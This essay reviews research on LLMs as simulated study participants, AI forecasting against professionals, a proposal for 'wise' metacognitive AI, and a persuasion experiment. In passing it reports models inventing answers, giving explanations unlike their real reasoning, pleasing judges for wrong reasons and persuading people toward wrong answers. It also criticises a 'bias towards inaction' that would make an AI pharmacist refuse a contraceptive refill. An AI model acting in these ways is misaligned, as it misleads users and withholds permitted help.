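M. J. Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, and Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist of science, have criticised this kind of research since 2024, when they examined scientists' hopes for AI in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024). Their most direct challenge to simulated participants is *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science* (Crockett and Messeri, 2025), in which they warned that the method could entrench practices that already narrow the field and make researchers think their findings apply more widely than they do.

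Crockett (2026), in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, cites the *Science* article as an example of optimism about AI and adds objections. Scientists may treat an LLM's output as objective even though it reflects the views of its engineers and of the people in its training data. Companies keep that data secret and adjust their models without notice, so other researchers can't reproduce the results. Researchers may come to favour questions that suit the tools, and industry funding may push them towards those that suit technology companies.

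Grossmann and his co-authors had already acknowledged much of this. They wrote that models carry social biases from their training data and from how they are built, that secrecy makes findings hard to replicate, and that researchers should use open models, which Crockett also calls for. The 2023 article also mentions monoculture, but only as one item in a list of ethical concerns.

Grossmann and his colleagues disagree with Crockett and Messeri mainly about diversity. In their *Science* article, Grossmann and his colleagues expected LLMs to widen the range of people that social scientists can study, whereas Crockett and Messeri expect LLMs to narrow it. The article does not discuss industry funding or Crockett's broader worry that scientists will hand their judgement over to companies.

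Some evidence supports the critics. *Beyond WEIRD* compared human survey answers with answers generated by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, the kind of society that most psychology participants come from.) The simulated answers were reasonably similar to the human ones on average in all three countries, but the correlations tended to be weaker outside the United States, which makes the model less useful in the places where social scientists most need help.

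*AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, a reply to Crockett and Messeri, calls their critique "correct but incomplete". It distinguishes replacing participants with LLMs from using LLMs to make research with diverse people easier. The distinction seems right, but the reply defends a different use of LLMs from the one Crockett and Messeri criticized.

### How well the simulations work

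In one test, Gao and colleagues (2025) had a range of LLMs play a money game, as reported in *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates*. Two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20 dollars and receive what they ask for, but a player who asks for exactly one dollar less than the other also gets a 20-dollar bonus. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on, so the choices show how many steps ahead people think. None of the LLMs produced results like those of human players, according to Discover's *How AI Systems Fail the Human Test*.

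Steve Bickley, of the School of Economics and Finance at Queensland University of Technology in Australia, describes a more encouraging study, in which GPT-4 predicted how Americans would respond in survey experiments. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real results, and it often identified the more effective messages. Bickley still doesn't think such predictions can reliably replace studies of people.

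The two findings are compatible, because a model can rank messages correctly while misjudging the size of their effects or how much people differ from one another. Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico* describes the work of the researcher Jacy Anthis, who notes that LLMs often give less varied answers than people do, the reverse of what Grossmann and his colleagues hoped in *Science*. A good ranking may be enough to choose which of 20 messages to test on real people, but it isn't enough to estimate how many people hold an opinion.

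Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Validating language models as study participants*, disputes the common practice of treating a good correlation with past human studies as proof that simulated participants work. Researchers mainly want to use simulated participants for questions that people haven't yet been asked, and success on old questions doesn't show which new ones a model will get wrong. The results above come from models well behind today's best, so newer ones may do better.

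LLMs may also be contaminating the human data that researchers would check them against. Grossmann and his coauthors predicted in *Science* that bots would undermine online platforms for recruiting participants, because their answers would become indistinguishable from people's. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, ran an attention task with 39 participants from Prolific and found that several had response times much like those of a simulated bot. It is harder to show how many bots already pass as people than to show that they could, and Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, question whether AI contamination of surveys is real and substantial, though one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

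### Tetlock's forecast

The *Science* article suggested that future LLMs might combine clashing views into better forecasts than people make. Tetlock went much further in a University of Waterloo press release of June 2023, *AI could replace humans in social science research*. "Large language models will revolutionize human-based forecasting in the next 3 years," he said. He added that "it won't make sense for humans unassisted by AIs to venture probabilistic judgments in ...", and put the chance of that at 90 per cent. Tetlock made the prediction without Grossmann or the other authors, and its three-year period ended in June 2026.

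The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) gives the bot team's scores, where zero means a tie and a negative number means the professionals won.

| Period | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
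| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). So by Tetlock's deadline, the best bots had roughly caught up with a team of professionals, after losing badly a year earlier. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer. The result also depends on which bots are on the team, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

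Other evidence also suggests that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters or is close to doing so. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) went within a year from thinking that LLMs couldn't compete with the best human forecasters to thinking they were close. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the answer.

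Tetlock was largely right that LLMs would transform forecasting within three years. His claim about unassisted humans is harder to judge because Metaculus compares professionals with bots, not people who use AI with people who don't. De Neufville reports that top forecasters already use AI for research. If the professionals in the Metaculus comparison did so, the bots matched AI-assisted people, and unassisted people would probably have done worse. If they didn't, the best unassisted forecasters could still match the bots.

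Either way, most people in policy debates are not professional forecasters and would probably do better to consult a good AI system before naming a probability. That supports Tetlock's advice, but his phrase "won't make sense" is too vague to score, which is surprising because he has spent his career scoring experts' forecasts. He also did not predict whether people would take the advice, saying that how they react "is another matter".

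## The proposal for wise machines and other writing on AI, 2024 to 2026

Many of the decisions that interest Grossmann have no answer that can be checked later, unlike questions in a forecasting contest. Someone who turns down a job abroad won't find out how that life would have gone. BBC Science Focus' *The one surprising habit shared by the world's best decision-makers* gives the example of choosing a romantic partner, where humour, kindness and looks can't be measured in a common unit. Grossmann told the magazine that "you can't apply many game theory principles or probability theory" to such choices.

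Grossmann and Samuel Johnson, another Waterloo psychologist, wrote about these decisions in *Cultivating wisdom through metacognition* (2025). They focus on radical uncertainty, where nobody can list the possible outcomes or give them sensible probabilities. People often fall back on habit, a rule of thumb or the example of someone they admire, but Grossmann and Johnson argue that these often fail when a problem is ill-defined or when the decision will change the person making it. They recommend metacognition, in which they include regulating one's goals and emotions as well as one's thoughts, though they concede that it is not a cure-all. Including goals and emotions partly answers Glück's complaint about the 2020 consensus model.

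### Two versions of the proposal

Johnson and Grossmann then applied the idea to machines, with nine co-authors including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell. Johnson is first author and shares the role of corresponding author with Grossmann. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) posted the first preprint in November, and *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published the revised version, *Imagining and building wise machines*, in 2026.

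The proposal for wise machines is an opinion article and reports no new experiment, but the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems* calls it a "new study" and the first to suggest realistic ways to build wisdom into AI. "First" is debatable, since the proposal cites Karlan and Allen's 2024 paper on engineering wisdom for learning machines.

Johnson and colleagues made their main claim more cautious in the published version. In the preprint's abstract, they traced AI's shortcomings to "one overarching failure: AI systems lack wisdom". In the published abstract, they wrote only that AI systems "particularly struggle" with the kind of metacognition that wisdom requires. They also wrote in 2024 that alignment might not be "a feasible or even desirable engineering goal", but in 2026 they proposed wise social interaction "in addition to or perhaps instead of alignment".

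The change is smaller in the body of the article, where Johnson and colleagues still suggest that a lack of wisdom underlies AI's failures in robustness, explainability, cooperation and safety. They cite evidence of individual failures but no experiment in which better metacognition reduced all four kinds.

### Intractable problems and what to do about them

Johnson and colleagues call a problem intractable when analytic methods such as optimisation can't solve it. They list several ways this can happen. In the table below, the examples of the siblings, the election and the patient come from the article, and the others are added for illustration.

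| Kind of problem | Why calculation fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable | The values at stake have no common scale | Siblings weighing money against their relationship |
| Transformative | The outcome changes what the person wants | Having a first child |
| Radically uncertain | Nobody can list the outcomes or their probabilities | Planning an election campaign |
| Chaotic | Tiny differences at the start lead to very different results | The weather months ahead |
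| Nonstationary | The underlying process keeps changing | A market whose traders adapt |
| Out of distribution | The case lies far outside past experience | A patient unlike any the doctor has treated |
| Computationally explosive | Finding the best answer takes too much computing | Perfect play in chess |

People handle such problems with object-level strategies, which are ways of producing a candidate answer, such as rules of thumb, stories about how events might unfold, and formal calculations. People have many of these strategies, and they conflict, as with "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost". People therefore need metacognition to seek the inputs that a strategy needs, resolve conflicts between strategies, and monitor outcomes to catch answers that make no sense.

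The article's main example is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who doesn't understand a patient's symptoms. She shows intellectual humility by recognising that her usual strategies don't fit, then consults a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history. Now "trust your judgement" conflicts with "trust knowledgeable experts", so she considers whether anything unusual about the patient makes her colleague's expertise less relevant. She then accepts his view.

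Johnson and colleagues illustrate outcome monitoring with Willa, a mother who tells her quarrelling children to compromise. She would question that advice if she found that one child was taking advantage of the other. Daphne could likewise check that her colleague's suggestion makes sense before she treats anyone.

Daphne's case is a better example of humility than of intractability. Her patient presumably has a condition that a doctor can identify, and her colleague may know the missing fact. Willa's problem fits the definition better, because no test can determine how much money a sibling relationship is worth.

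The difference matters because the article focuses on perspectival metacognition, which was one half of the 2020 model. Perspectival metacognition is for problems where people's standpoints conflict and nobody can simply mark one correct, whereas checking a sum also uses metacognition but has a right answer. *Navigating the unknown*, a review of wisdom research, gives it a similar role, with the candidate strategies coming from proverbs, stories and admired people.

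Johnson and colleagues believe that perspectival metacognition is the main weakness of current AI. LLMs can sort maths problems by the method needed to solve them and, on easier problems, can judge whether a step helped. But they often invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and they misjudge their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. Much of this evidence is from 2024 and 2025, so today's models may do better. It also mostly concerns confidence and self-knowledge, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests don't measure the richer skills they have in mind. There is therefore little direct evidence for their central claim about AI.

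### The promised gains

They expect wise AI to be more robust, meaning it would give consistent answers, avoid systematic errors and cope with new situations. For instance, it would look for gaps in its training data and lower its confidence when a case was unfamiliar.

Whether wise AI would also be more explainable depends on an old dispute about how people explain their own decisions. On the classical view, people can observe and report their own reasons. Nick Chater, one of the co-authors, has argued instead that the mind is "flat", so that people see what they decided and then infer a plausible story about why. The article cites a 1977 paper by Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett, Grossmann's former adviser, to support the point that such stories may often be wrong. If AI is like the flat mind, better metacognition would produce more useful stories but not true reports of its reasoning.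 Johnson and colleagues acknowledge recent work in which models' explanations did not match their actual reasoning.

To cooperate, an AI has to understand others, judge what they say and make believable promises. People keep promises partly because breaking them brings shame, guilt and a bad reputation. Johnson and colleagues note that an AI might not share these emotions with its human partners and might overestimate what those partners can do. They also treat theory of mind as central. Lees and Young had criticised the 2020 model for leaving it out.

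The most convincing benefit of wise machines is everyday safety. A surgical robot or an AI tax adviser that could detect when it was likely to fail could ask for help before doing damage. The case that wise machines would prevent catastrophes is weaker, because that depends on a capable AI's goals as well as the quality of its reasoning.

### Strategies instead of values

AI alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's classic example of failure, an imaginary AI is told to make paper clips and converts the whole Earth into them. Johnson and colleagues think alignment also has a conceptual problem. People disagree about values, so engineers must decide whose to use. Today's values may also be wrong, and an AI fixed to them could hold back moral progress.

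They propose aligning AI with good reasoning strategies instead of the "right" values. One such strategy is a bias towards inaction, where the AI doesn't take an action that risks harm according to any one of several conflicting human norms. The AI would use metacognition to regulate this strategy, by learning what those norms are and avoiding overconfidence.

People may well agree on reasoning strategies more easily than on values, but the strategies still depend on values. Suppose a patient asks an AI pharmacist to renew a contraceptive prescription. Some religious norms count contraception as harmful, so an AI with a strict bias towards inaction would refuse, and refusing takes one side in the dispute. Its designers could instead have it weigh the norms against each other, but someone would still have to choose the weights.

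Besides relying on strategies, Johnson and colleagues want institutions such as governments and markets to channel what AI does, as these institutions already do with people's competing interests. Values could then keep evolving towards a "reflective equilibrium", which people reach by adjusting their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together.

The bigger difficulty is that the AI proposal is mostly about metacognition, whereas the 2020 model also required moral grounding. Johnson and colleagues reply that people with wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good, and that wise AI might too. They add that serving the common good can benefit even a selfish agent if it deals repeatedly with the same partners or has a reputation to protect.

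Neither point necessarily applies to machines. The people in those studies had human emotions and upbringings, which may have made them considerate. And an AI powerful enough to ignore its reputation would have no selfish reason to behave well. Johnson and colleagues leave open whether someone could use wise AI for malicious purposes.

### Training and testing

According to Johnson and colleagues, ordinary training is unlikely to produce wise metacognition because it typically rewards a model's outputs regardless of the reasoning behind them, so a model can please a human judge for the wrong reasons. They suggest first teaching the model to choose the right strategy, for instance to recognise when a question calls for intellectual humility, and then teaching it to carry the strategy out.

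For a question about an unusual combination of medicines, the first step would reward the model for recognising that it doesn't know enough. The second would reward it for asking about the patient's history rather than adding a disclaimer and answering anyway. Engineers could instead ask for the strategy and the answer together and reward the model only when both are right.

Johnson and colleagues also consider that training may not be enough, "just as no amount of language exposure will get a squirrel to talk". In that case engineers would have to change how the models are built. They could add checkpoints that pause the model when its confidence drops, or a separate module that audits its reasoning.

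The article provides no evidence that strategies learned on training cases would carry over to very different situations. An AI that has learned to name the right strategy or describe humility could also fail to act on it. Grossmann makes a similar point about people in *Wisdom is easier when it's someone else's problem* (2026), a post on his Substack newsletter, *No Easy Answers*. "Developing a wiser perspective doesn't guarantee we'll use it", he writes, and he offers himself as an example of a wisdom researcher who gets riled up and looks for ways to show that he is right.

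To test machine wisdom, Johnson and colleagues would start with the tasks psychologists use on people. An AI would read a detailed new dilemma and reflect on what to do next, and human raters or other models would score its reasoning. Some dilemmas would be ones an AI agent might face itself, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request.

This test would have the same weakness as Grossmann's original scoring method, which can reward habitual hedging. LLMs write fluent prose about uncertainty and other people's viewpoints, so one could probably score well without reasoning any better. Johnson and colleagues partly anticipate this problem. They want new scenarios, so that models can't rely on examples from their training data, and they call benchmarks only a start. They also want society to integrate such systems slowly, because nobody can fully judge a machine's wisdom in advance.

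They also respond to the worry that an attempt to build wise AI might fail or go wrong. They concede that it would add risk compared with halting all AI progress, but say it seems "clearly preferable" to racing ahead without wise metacognition. That is reasonable, but a developer has other options, such as slowing down or working on making AI easier to control.

Another reply is that AI will remain a collaborative tool "at least in the medium term", supporting human wisdom without replacing it. This reply was not in the 2024 preprint, and it quickly became outdated. Johnson and colleagues themselves say at the start of the article that AIs increasingly act as agents in the world. By late 2026, AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. People still set the goals but no longer supervise every decision, so the agents need good judgement sooner than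 the reply suggests.

### From wise machines to self-governing ones

Grossmann returned to the subject with two Waterloo colleagues in a position paper, *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026). They define metacognition in an AI system by what it does, without assuming that the system is conscious or can introspect.

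In their scheme, a system checks a feature of its own work, such as how closely several attempts at an answer agree. It interprets this as a signal, for example that the answer is unreliable. It then acts on the signal, perhaps by looking for more evidence, and the result changes how it behaves later. Monitoring counts as metacognitive only if the system can use it in this way, so an AI that printed "I may be wrong" under every answer and carried on as before would not qualify.

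Ji and colleagues also define a stopping point, m*, as the smallest number of further steps k after which the output is good enough for the task and respects the limits of its context:

m* = inf{k ≥ 0 : the output at step t + k is sufficient for goal g under limits L}

Under this formula, more reflection isn't always better, because a system should stop once it has reached m*. But an engineer can't use the formula to determine when that is until somebody defines "sufficient" and specifies the limits.

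Their case study is a loan applicant turned down by an automated system. The system could work out that a higher income would have changed its decision. That might be true but useless if the applicant can't raise their income, or if the bank changes its model before they reapply. Ji and colleagues want the system to decide whether to give, qualify, revise or withhold the advice, and they want people to be able to contest the result. They add that even a good warning fails if the user doesn't notice it or has no power to act on it, a point the wise-machines article treats only briefly. Like the earlier article, the paper reports no experiment.

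### An experiment on persuasion

Grossmann had a much smaller role, as one of 40 authors, in an experiment on how LLMs affect people's judgement. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people through Prolific. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some took it alone, while others chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, without being told which. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they had argued for.

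| | Correct answers with Claude | Correct answers with a human persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | 62.4% |

Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5 per cent of the time, against 59.9 per cent for human persuaders. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent right. Compared with that baseline, Claude raised accuracy more than human persuaders did when it argued for correct answers, and lowered it more when it argued for incorrect ones.

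A follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, gave less clear results. The model was significantly more persuasive than humans only when arguing for wrong answers, and Liu and colleagues had to compare it with the human persuaders from the first experiment.

Claude's advantage started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question. The decline came mainly on questions where it argued for the wrong answer, which suggests that people learned to distrust it. Claude also hedged less than people did and used more extreme words, such as "completely" and "totally". These words were associated with greater compliance and statistically explained part of Claude's advantage, although this analysis can't show that they caused it.

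The result matters to the case for humble machines because, if sounding certain makes an AI more persuasive, developers who want persuasive products have a reason not to make it sound less certain. But hedging predicted neither more nor less compliance, so an AI that admitted uncertainty wouldn't necessarily lose influence.

### Speaking and writing alone

Grossmann also promoted the wise-machines proposal in the University of Waterloo's press release, saying that breaking wisdom down into specific strategies gives "a concrete roadmap for building AI that doesn't just compute, but reasons wisely". Nobody has yet shown that the suggested training works, so "roadmap" is optimistic. According to the European University Institute's *Imagining and building wise machines*, he was to present the argument in Florence on 6 May 2026, with Claire Boine, who works on AI governance, as discussant.

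On his Substack, Grossmann also makes a criticism that applies to the proposal, although he is writing about people rather than machines. In *A wiser society, one person at a time?* (2026), he describes asking his podcast guests how to change communities so that societies decide more wisely. Most gave advice for individuals, such as regulating emotions or considering other perspectives. Grossmann calls this "trickle-up wisdom" and argues that what is good for each person can be bad for the group.

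He gives his own lab, which studied intellectual humility, as an example. As a new professor, he focused on each trainee's individual performance, which led to competition and mistrust, and students hid their difficulties and mistakes. The lab took years to recover, partly by giving its members credit for helping and criticising one another.

Most of the wise-machines article is about making an individual AI system reason better, so it is open to the same objection. Several AI agents could each show humility and still make a bad decision together, for instance if each deferred to the others and none checked the facts. Johnson and colleagues propose having AI agents cross-check one another, and they discuss institutions, but they say much less about designing those institutions than about training the machines.
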